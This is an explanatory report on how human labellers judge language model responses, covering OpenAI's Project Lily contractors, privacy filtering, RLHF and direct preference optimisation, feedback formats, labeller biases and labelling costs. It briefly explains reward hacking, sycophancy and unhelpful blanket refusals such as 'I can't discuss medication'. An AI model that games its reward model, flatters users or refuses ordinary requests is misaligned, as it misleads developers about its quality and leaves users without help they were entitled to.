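# Human labelling of language model responses: cost, screening work and the limits of thumbs-up feedback

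## What human labellers do and how their judgments train a model

A language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pay people to judge the models' responses. The companies use these judgments to help train the next version, decide whether it is fit for release, and find responses that could do harm. The people who do this work are called labellers, annotators or raters. A label is a single judgment recorded by one person, about one response or a pair of responses to the same prompt (the text a user types).

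OpenAI has hundreds of contractors doing one version of this job under the internal name Project Lily. Cox (2026) described the work in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media based on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and reads what a real ChatGPT user wrote, sometimes a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of responses that ChatGPT generated. Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, reports that the contractor marks at least three passages in each of four responses, explains what is right or wrong with them, and scores each response from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly open to improvement). The summary is probably useful because it makes the contractor decide what the user is asking for before grading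 anything.

Much of the grading concerns manner. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), contractors look for stray emojis, condescension, stock "AI-speak" and sycophancy. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Contractors also mark down any response that presents the model as a person, for instance by claiming experience as a chef. The accounts differ on how far contractors check facts. One guide that Cox quotes asks for "helpful and accurate assistance", while Tech Times UK reports that contractors flag only obvious mistakes, which would leave fact-checking to other teams. One contractor called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions keep changing and often clash.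 If so, labels from different months may reflect different rules.

### What the contractor learns about the user

The dashboard omits the username but sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt. This summary describes what the user has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, the part of the world where they live. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the matter private. OpenAI instructs contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises a potential safety concern, so they act as a second check after an automatic one.

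The automatic check is a version of Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details before a conversation reaches the contractors. It covers eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's test on a standard benchmark, the public version caught 98% of these details. The benchmark text is synthetic and probably tidier than real chats, though OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may do better. In the model card, the technical document published with the filter, OpenAI (2026) lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the likely misses, and warns that performance may drop on text in languages other than English. The filter also has trouble with short messages, which give it little context.

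The filter has a bigger gap by design, because it targets identifiers and often keeps context that is not strongly tied to a person. OpenAI writes that it is "not an anonymization tool". None of its eight categories covers an illness, a divorce or a job, so a user's account of these can reach a contractor with only the name removed, and the memory summary may appear directly above it.

With hundreds of readers and more than 900 million users, the chance that a contractor reads any one conversation must be low. OpenAI's help page about consumer data states that authorised staff and outside service providers may read user content to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and that it may send selected content to providers for data annotation. OpenAI excludes business accounts from model training by default. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, searched two other OpenAI texts on 15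 September, the help article on training and the European privacy policy, and found no explicit mention of human readers in either. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that OpenAI pointed to a help page only after 404 Media had published its report. Constantin also cites a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies before it passes their data on, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. On that reading, a company that hides usernames must still inform its users. Other companies also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed that it reviews chats from users who opt in, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

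### Who gives the judgments

General contractors do work that needs careful reading but no particular qualification. Nieman Lab describes a freelancer on the platform Outlier who works in half-hour blocks, reading real anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT and rating the responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For a cover letter, she checks that it uses the experience named in the job description, makes grammatical sense and strikes the right tone. Counts of this workforce are rare, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The number of labels could be very different, because these are exchanges with a model and many are open-ended conversation.

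Specialists judge responses that a general contractor cannot verify. According to a Guardian report reproduced by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Google's raters work in fields as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Specialists often write as well as judge. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, where hundreds of people wrote prompts, then an ideal response to each and a detailed checklist defining what made that response ideal. Another person or a model can use the checklist to grade later responses to the same prompt.

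The third source is the product's users, who are not labellers in the sense used here. A labeller is paid to judge whatever the company assigns, following instructions. A user who clicks a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji has no instructions, usually sees only one response, and reacts only when they feel like it. Users have the advantage of knowing what they wanted, which a Project Lily contractor has to guess. But they often cannot tell whether the answer is right, and that may be why they asked the question.

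Even so, Anthropic lists data from user feedback and bug reports among the things that may go into its training mix. Users who rate a response can also share more than they intend. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out of training rates a response, the entire conversation may be used for training.

### What a label is for

Developers put labels to four uses. The first is training, which the rest of this section explains.

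The second is evaluation before release. People compare the new model's responses with those of an older or rival model, and the developer counts how often they prefer the new model's. These labels have to stay out of training, because a model tuned on a set of judgments will look good when measured against the same set.

The third kind of work, screening, means reading responses to find those that break a safety policy. Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the work it buys from labelling platforms, according to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by ConductAtlas. Adversarial testing means trying to provoke the model into misbehaving.

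The fourth use is checking AI judges, which are language models that score or compare responses in place of a person. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small example. For each of 150 prompts, the researchers took one response from a model before a round of training and one from after it. Three non-expert annotators compared each pair without knowing which response was which, and four AI judges compared the same pairs. Reporting the two majority votes side by side shows readers whether the training helped and whether the AI judges preferred the later responses as much as the annotators did.

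A safety label, used in screening, records whether a response breaks a policy, while a quality label records how well it serves the person who asked. Suppose a user asks how many sleeping pills to take with wine to get through the night. A response that clearly and politely names a number is helpful in that it answers the question, but it could kill the user, so it should fail on safety whatever its quality label. A response that reads, in full, "I can't discuss medication" passes on safety because it breaks no policy, but it is close to worthless because the user still doesn't know that the mixture is dangerous.

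A labeller who can only say which of two responses is better has to weigh one failing against another, and the label doesn't record how. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which annotators first score each response alone on fixed requirements, including safety and factual grounding, and only then compare responses side by side. Project Lily separates safety from quality more crudely, by having the contractor grade quality and escalate anything that looks unsafe.

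### Preference tuning

A newly built model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually begin by training it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers for it to imitate. They then use preference tuning to move the model towards responses that people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI made famous in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It works as follows.

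1. Sample responses. The developer has the model answer each prompt several times. Generation involves chance, so the answers differ. In an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. Another suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it.
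2. Collect comparisons. A labeller marks which response is better. If the labeller scores or ranks four responses to one prompt, as in Project Lily, the developer can extract up to six such pairs.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The developer adjusts it until the responses that labellers preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
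4. Train against the reward model. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to read any of these.

The last step saves on labelling, because a limited number of labels can guide training on any number of new responses. It is also dangerous, because the language model will drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

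Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is much older than language models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%.

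The formula is based on a simple model in which each response has a fixed worth, and the labeller perceives that worth with some random error and chooses whichever response looks better at that moment. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

The developer fits the model by adjusting it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose the model currently scores A one point above B, which gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A label for A is the more likely result and widens the gap slightly, in proportion to 0.27. A label for B is less likely and narrows the gap by more, in proportion to 0.73. The two effects balance when 73 of every 100 labels favour A, so the gap settles at the size that reproduces the labellers' actual split.

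The predictions of a reward model fitted this way depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so, as Zeng and colleagues note, comparisons alone do not determine a unique set of scores. This matters to anyone who buys labels because the model learns which response is better but not whether either is good enough.

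The formula also treats all disagreement as random error. If ten labellers compare the two answers about sleeping pills and split five to five, because half put safety first and half put directness first, the best-fitting gap is zero, even though all ten saw a large difference. Two responses that nobody could tell apart would get the same gap.

In the final step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the model they started with. Zeng and colleagues show that, in the ideal result, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. A one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against a competitor by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a small error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in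 behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation inverts that relation, so the score of a response becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. The developer can then adjust the language model directly until these implied scores fit the labellers' choices. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes, this omits both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

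## Choosing what to ask: thumbs, scales, comparisons, rubrics or written comments

Preference tuning usually uses comparisons, but a developer can ask labellers for other kinds of judgment, and the choice affects what the model can learn. Suppose a user asks how hot chicken has to get before it is safe to eat. Response A gives the right figure, 74 °C, but only in the fifth of six paragraphs, after much advice to consult a food safety professional. Response B gives 55 °C in two friendly, confident sentences, and following it could make someone ill. The ranking also includes response C, which refuses to answer, and response D, which gives the right figure in one sentence. A careful labeller might record the following.

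| Format | Label | What the label leaves out | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | A: down. B: down. | Why each failed, and that only B is dangerous | 1 bit per response |
| Five-point scale | A: 3. B: 1. | Why each lost points | 2.3 bits per response |
| Comparison | A is better. | By how much, and whether A is good enough | 1 bit per pair |
| Ranking of four | D, A, C, B | The size of each gap, and whether any is good enough | 4.6 bits per set |
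| Rubric: right figure, figure comes early, nothing irrelevant | A: yes, no, no. B: no, yes, yes. | Any fault the rubric's author did not foresee | 3 bits per response |
| Written critique | A: "Correct but far too long." B: "Wrong, and unsafe." | A score that training can use directly | No fixed limit |

The developer can't tell from either thumbs-down whether the fault was accuracy, tone, length or a refusal, so they can't see that A needs cutting and B needs correcting. The rubric separates these faults, but B would still win by two yeses to one if each yes counted equally. The rubric's author has to give the correct figure more weight or make it a condition of passing.

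Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, tested a feedback form on 13 eBay users and found that they disagreed on whether the thumbs rated the text just generated or the whole feature. Users also found the scope of a five-star scale unclear and the scale itself too fine-grained. Most liked having a short list of preset reasons, and they also appreciated an optional text box.

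### How much information a label can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with n equally likely values carries log₂(n) bits, so a five-point scale carries at most about 2.3 bits. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. The ranking gives results for six pairs of responses but carries fewer than six bits, because some results follow from others. For example, if D beats A and A beats C, then D must beat C.

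An answer carries less information on average when some values are more likely than others. The average in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible values, where p is the probability of each. If 90% of thumbs point up, a thumb carries 0.47 bits. If users react to only 0.1% of responses, a rate that a later section examines, the presence or absence of a reaction carries about 0.011 bits per response. A thousand responses would then yield about 11 bits, but nearly all of that identifies which response drew the reaction. Whether the one expected thumb points up or down adds at most one bit.

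These figures are upper limits because they assume error-free labels. If a labeller picks the better response two times in three, the comparison gives only about 0.08 bits of information about which one is better. People also tend not to use the whole scale, which further lowers the figure for ratings.

We also can't tell from the number of bits whether a label measures the right thing. A labeller who always picks the longer response supplies a full, perfectly repeatable bit per pair, but that bit records only which response is longer.

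### Ratings against rankings

Two formats applied to the same responses can give different winners. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, from 1 to 7. Separately, they had people pick the better response in pairs of the same responses or call the two equal. When the researchers converted the ratings into rankings, the two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

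Most of these disagreements are mild. For 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising if the responses were close. The formats named opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs where both named a winner. Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the ranking format, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side chose "equal".

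The annotators' explanations suggest that the feedback format mattered too. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while those who rated the responses marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

The format of the test also changed which training data looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one. That difference is too small to mean much, but the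 large advantage for comparisons disappeared. A developer who trains on comparisons should therefore test the result in at least one other format.

### Rubrics against comparisons

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison on legal work. In the study, 51 lawyers judged responses to 30 realistic legal tasks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the responses at three intended levels of quality by asking for different degrees of depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three in pairs.

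The comparisons favoured the response intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments widened the gap between comparisons and rubrics. The ranking built from all the comparisons on a task had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubrics. Random errors in comparisons cancel as more people contribute, but if a rubric omits something important, everyone who uses it will miss it. Yang and colleagues also found that responses from different levels received the same points on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time. Perhaps the rubrics mostly checked for content that all three responses contained, while the responses differed mainly in depth or nuance.

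But the lawyers may have been responding largely to length. The response intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers brought back 12 lawyers, kept each excellent response, and regenerated the weaker one to be the longer of the two. Across 300 judgments of the new pairs, the excellent response's share of wins was 43.7%, down from 70.3%.

If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent responses would have won about 57% of the time at equal length. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although length may have helped the better responses under the rubrics too. The longer drafts may also have contained more useful analysis, so some of the apparent bias toward length may reflect good judgment.

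Another reason to doubt this measure is that, in comparisons, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the response intended to be better only 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most experienced lawyers may value something other than what the prompts asked for. The study is good evidence for using comparisons when speed matters, but weaker evidence that they measure legal quality better. Rubrics also show a developer which requirement a response failed, which comparisons can't do.

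### Marked passages and written comments

Labellers who have already read both responses carefully can explain their choice in little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), labellers highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better response. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. The responses were long and the questions deliberately hard, so the percentage increase would probably be larger for short chats.

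The researchers then had the model that wrote the responses, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new preference pair in which the later version was preferred. Counting the original choice, a pair of responses could yield an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one.

When human judges compared the models, the one trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, against 1465 for the one trained on ordinary comparisons. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of matchups. A model trained only on first drafts paired with final rewrites reached 1612, so most of the gain did not depend on having more pairs. The evidence is thin, though, as the 95% interval for the gap between stepwise rewrites and comparisons ran from 4 to 247 points, and nobody knows whether the method would improve a much stronger model.

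Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still agree with each other's marks. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't treat an unmarked passage as correct.

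Free-form comments can describe faults that no checklist anticipates, but someone has to turn them into training data. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), people write several pieces of feedback on a response, and people then use that feedback to edit it. The dataset does not record which comment led to which edit. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts chose among three responses on three dimensions and wrote down strengths and possible improvements. A language model then condensed the comments into themes to guide revision. This saves human time, but the developer depends on the model to summarise the comments accurately.

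### How length and confidence affect labellers

Estimates of length bias vary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always choosing the longer response matches 57.1% of human labels from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, and 57.7% of those in the PRISM dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the bias as consistent but modest. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of it, but they capped responses at roughly a hundred words, which left little room for padding.

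Even a modest bias matters, because preference tuning can amplify it. Removing length from the data is a poor remedy, since some questions need a long answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences. The methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

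A confident tone can hide errors from annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing annotators these instructions. They checked a sample themselves and found that annotators missed more factual errors when the response sounded assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though good responses may tend to sound more assertive.

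*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a more recent experiment, varied the signal of confidence directly. People gave responses labelled "high confidence" an average accuracy rating of 3.77, against 3.62 for those labelled "low confidence". Correct responses also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Participants had trouble telling correct responses from incorrect ones, and the confidence label affected their ratings as much as actual correctness did.

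Well-placed expressions of doubt can help people catch errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a puzzle study with 210 participants. People accepted 78.3% of wrong moves that came with generic messages but only 36.4% in the condition with hedged messages. Acceptance of correct moves fell only from 79.0% to 73.7%. But the researchers used the right answers to decide where to hedge. When hedges followed the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and 60.1% of correct ones.

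However, more forceful language is not always more popular. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment with a word game in which plain advice satisfied people more than advice with added hedges or emphasis. The main danger for a developer is that tone is easier to judge than facts. Asking labellers to check the facts before giving an overall verdict, and allowing them time to do so, is probably a better safeguard than warning them about confident prose.

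### Allowing "tie" and "cannot judge"

People often call ties when they can. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed a collection of arguments in which 14–18% of human judgments were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of votes were ties in three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena.

A single tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues found that ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the closeness of the models' ratings barely predicted them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting a correlation of −0.575 between the size of one model's lead over another and the share of ties. But that analysis used pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, and averaging over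 so many votes can reveal a pattern that is nearly invisible in a single vote. A developer may therefore still learn a good deal about two models from their tie rate over hundreds of votes.

The case for forcing a choice rests partly on tests of AI judges. *GenArena* (2026) tested an AI judge on pairs of images where people saw a clear winner. The judge was right 83.9% of the time when it had to choose and 54.9% when it could call a tie, because it called ties too often. Human labellers may also call ties to avoid effort, but forcing them to choose between two equally good answers records a random choice as a preference. A tie option is worth having if the developer watches for labellers who overuse it. It should also separate "both good" from "both bad", since only the second shows that something needs fixing.

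"Cannot judge" means that the labeller lacks the knowledge or evidence to decide. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, reviewed revised responses from many fields. They marked some examples as "unfamiliar" and could not rule out that the revisions had introduced new errors. Labellers without such an option have to guess or skip the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that adding "I don't know" to opinion surveys greatly changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people otherwise answer without having a view. A "cannot judge" label also identifies the items that should go to a specialist.

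### Asking about safety and helpfulness separately

Hosking and colleagues also tested how well a single quality score reflects particular faults. One group of annotators scored 900 responses from 1 to 5, while another answered ten yes-or-no questions about the same responses, including whether they were harmful, refused a reasonable request or contained factual errors. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Harm had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the responses were harmful. A model trained on such scores would learn to refuse less but would learn almost nothing about harm. With a separate safety question, the developer can record these rare failures and decide how much they count.

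Separate questions do not guarantee independent answers. The researchers included some responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor impression of a response's relevance had apparently affected their judgement of its accuracy. Having different people answer the safety and helpfulness questions would reduce this effect, but each response would need a second reading.

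User feedback forms should also separate reports of harm from ratings of quality. When Frik and colleagues gave people scenarios involving serious harm, some skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report the problem. But the preset reasons in existing products only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content.

### Which format suits which purpose

Comparisons are a sensible default for preference tuning because they are quick and the training methods already use them. If the responses are long, the developer should also ask labellers to mark passages, since they have already done most of the reading. The developer also needs absolute judgments when deciding whether a model is fit for release, because a new model can beat the old one on most prompts and still be unsafe.

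Safety rules, factual claims and formatting requirements call for a yes-or-no question on each point, answered by someone able to check it. A scale is useful for tracking whether responses are good enough over time, provided its instructions define each number. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and AI judges agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale, which is a reason to use it if an AI judge will later take over the scoring.

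Written critiques are most useful early on, when the developer does not yet know what is going wrong. A few hundred comments may reveal faults common enough to add to a rubric. Thumbs suit users, who have little reason to fill in a form. A thumbs-down should still open a short list of reasons, with an optional comment box and a visible way to report harm.

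## What human labels cost

A developer who has chosen a format still has to work out whether they can afford it. This formula gives a first estimate:

cost = items × labels per item × (minutes per label ÷ 60) × hourly rate × (1 + review share) + fixed costs

An item is whatever the labeller judges, such as a pair of responses. The review share is the time reviewers spend checking labels divided by the time labellers spend making them. The formula uses the same pay rate for both groups. Fixed costs cover writing the guidelines and recruiting and training the labellers.

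Suppose the developer wants 100,000 comparisons and buys three labels for each, since people often disagree. At four minutes per label, the 300,000 labels take 20,000 hours, which cost $500,000 at $25 an hour. Review adds 20%, bringing the total before fixed costs to $600,000, or $6 per comparison. With specialists at $100 an hour, the same total is $2.4 million, or $24 per comparison.

Here is the same order with different times per label.

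| Time per label | Labelling hours | Cost at $25 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2,500 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1 hour | 300,000 | $9 million | $36 million |
| 3.5 hours | 1,050,000 | $31.5 million | $126 million |

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the bill before fixed costs. Time per label varies the most. The hourly rates in this section run from about $12 to $400, a ratio of about 33 to 1, while the task times run from about two minutes to eight hours, or 250 to 1. The order in the bottom row is unrealistic, and a developer whose tasks take hours has to buy far fewer labels.

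Longer tasks also make fixed costs a smaller share of the total. Spending $50,000 on guidelines, recruitment and training would be 40% of the total for 30-second labels at $25 an hour, 8% for four-minute labels and less than 0.2% for labels that take 3.5 hours. In a pilot, however, nearly all the money goes on preparation, because labelling 500 comparisons at the first set of rates costs only $3,000.

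Cutting spending on preparation is a mistake. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a fact-checker who blames poor instructions for 75% of poor or unusable work. That figure is one person's guess, but the worker also described three or four revisions in a row and hundreds of wasted hours, some of which the employer had paid for.

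### How long a label takes

The two studies of labelling time described earlier fall on either side of four minutes. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, while CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. At $100 an hour, the budget would be about $1.2 million using the lawyers' time and $4.2 million using the labellers'. The lower figure is probably too low even for the lawyers' tasks, because the total depends on the mean time, which a few very slow comparisons can pull well above the median.

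Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, the family of models it released in 2023, according to the accompanying paper. At one label per comparison, four minutes per label, $25 an hour and 20% review, the labour would cost about $2.8 million. Meta's labellers also wrote the prompts, so four minutes may be too short.

### What labellers earn

Generalists in the United States earn about as much as shop and warehouse workers. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, which ran from April to July 2025, reported a median of $15 an hour. Part-time employees earned $14.60, full-time employees $21 and independent contractors $20.50. One worker in Missouri said Telus, which supplies raters to Google, paid $12 to $14.

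Specialists can earn many times as much. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the rates recruiters advertise to attract attention, which are up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top of the specialist market at "$150 an hour and beyond".

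The job board AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* every day from the platforms' public listings. On 4 December 2026, the rate card covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour in mathematics and science, and the same in adversarial testing. Within a field, pay varies widely between platforms, as the medians for roles in all countries show.

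| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Where each platform hires explains only some of the gap. Even when AITraining.jobs counted only roles open to US residents, the top platform for a given kind of work typically offered 4.35 times as much as the bottom one. The listings don't show how many hours anyone gets or whether the rate lasts. The worked budget's rates of $25 for US generalists and $100 for US specialists are reasonable, but a developer who needs a litigator or a surgeon should expect to pay more.

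### How many people do this work

Companies that supply labellers describe their workforces in ways that are hard to compare. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI advertises its labellers' credentials, citing lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records, but this doesn't show how many people are available.

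According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network. If the weekly figure is still about right, fewer than 1% of them work in a given week. The weekly figure is more useful for planning a project, since most people in a network may never have completed a task. The same caution probably applies to Scale AI's 700,000.

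Specialists are a growing part of the market, though generalists still outnumber them on some platforms. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

### What the customer pays

The worked budget covers what labellers earn. A developer who buys through a supplier also pays for recruitment, software, management and profit.

Mercor's finances give the best available estimate of the difference. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that the company took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, adds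 that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

At that ratio, a customer pays $37.50 for an hour of work for which the labeller gets $25. The $600,000 budget rises to $900,000, and the $2.4 million budget to $3.6 million. Llama 2's comparisons would have cost about $4.2 million, which is what Mercor now takes in every 1.25 days.

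The same figures give a rough estimate of how much work each person gets. Two-thirds of $614 million, spread over 26 weeks and 30,000 people, comes to about $525 per person per week, or ten to eleven hours' work at $50 an hour. This is an average, so a small group could be working full time while many people do very little, and the headcount may not come from the same months as the revenue. Still, the estimate suggests that most of these jobs don't provide a full-time living.

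Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The margin could rise without pay cuts because the company also plans to change what it sells, for example by offering simulated software environments where models can train with less human judgment.

Some labellers lose a second share to a staffing agency. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, hires some directly and others through at least seven subcontractors. The Nation (2025) reports that the agencies' cut left subcontracted workers with about two-thirds of the wages of their directly hired coworkers. The gap between what a developer pays and what a labeller earns can be even wider, as in the Kenyan screening contract described in the next section. A developer that pays more therefore can't assume that labellers will earn more, unless the contract sets a wage.

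### Why developers moved from quick judgments to rubrics

Early chat models relied on thousands of people who wrote sample answers and scored the models' answers. Dzieza describes a growing worry in the industry that this approach would stop improving the models much. Chatbots trained on these scores had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work.

Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can attempt a task thousands of times and learn from the results without anyone reading them. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write rubrics and ideal answers to use instead, like those in the Mercor project described earlier. Other workers grade the rubrics, and the review term in the formula includes the cost of that grading.

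Writing a rubric takes much longer than comparing responses, and customers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that current models fail. The specialist then has to find such a task before writing the rubric. This search probably takes longer as models improve, so progress in AI can raise the price of additional useful human data.

One retail expert had to design inventory-dashboard requests that the models would fail. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At $100 an hour plus 20% for review, an eight-hour task costs $960 and a 3.5-hour task costs $420. The $2.4 million that bought 100,000 comparisons would buy about 5,700 of the shorter tasks.

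Comparisons are less of a bargain than they seem, because a rubric is reusable. If an AI judge uses a $420 rubric to score 1,000 responses, the human labour costs 42 cents per response. Comparisons can also be reused, by training a reward model on them, but the developer then depends on what that model has learned from the labellers' choices. With a rubric, the specialist has written the criteria down, so someone can correct them.

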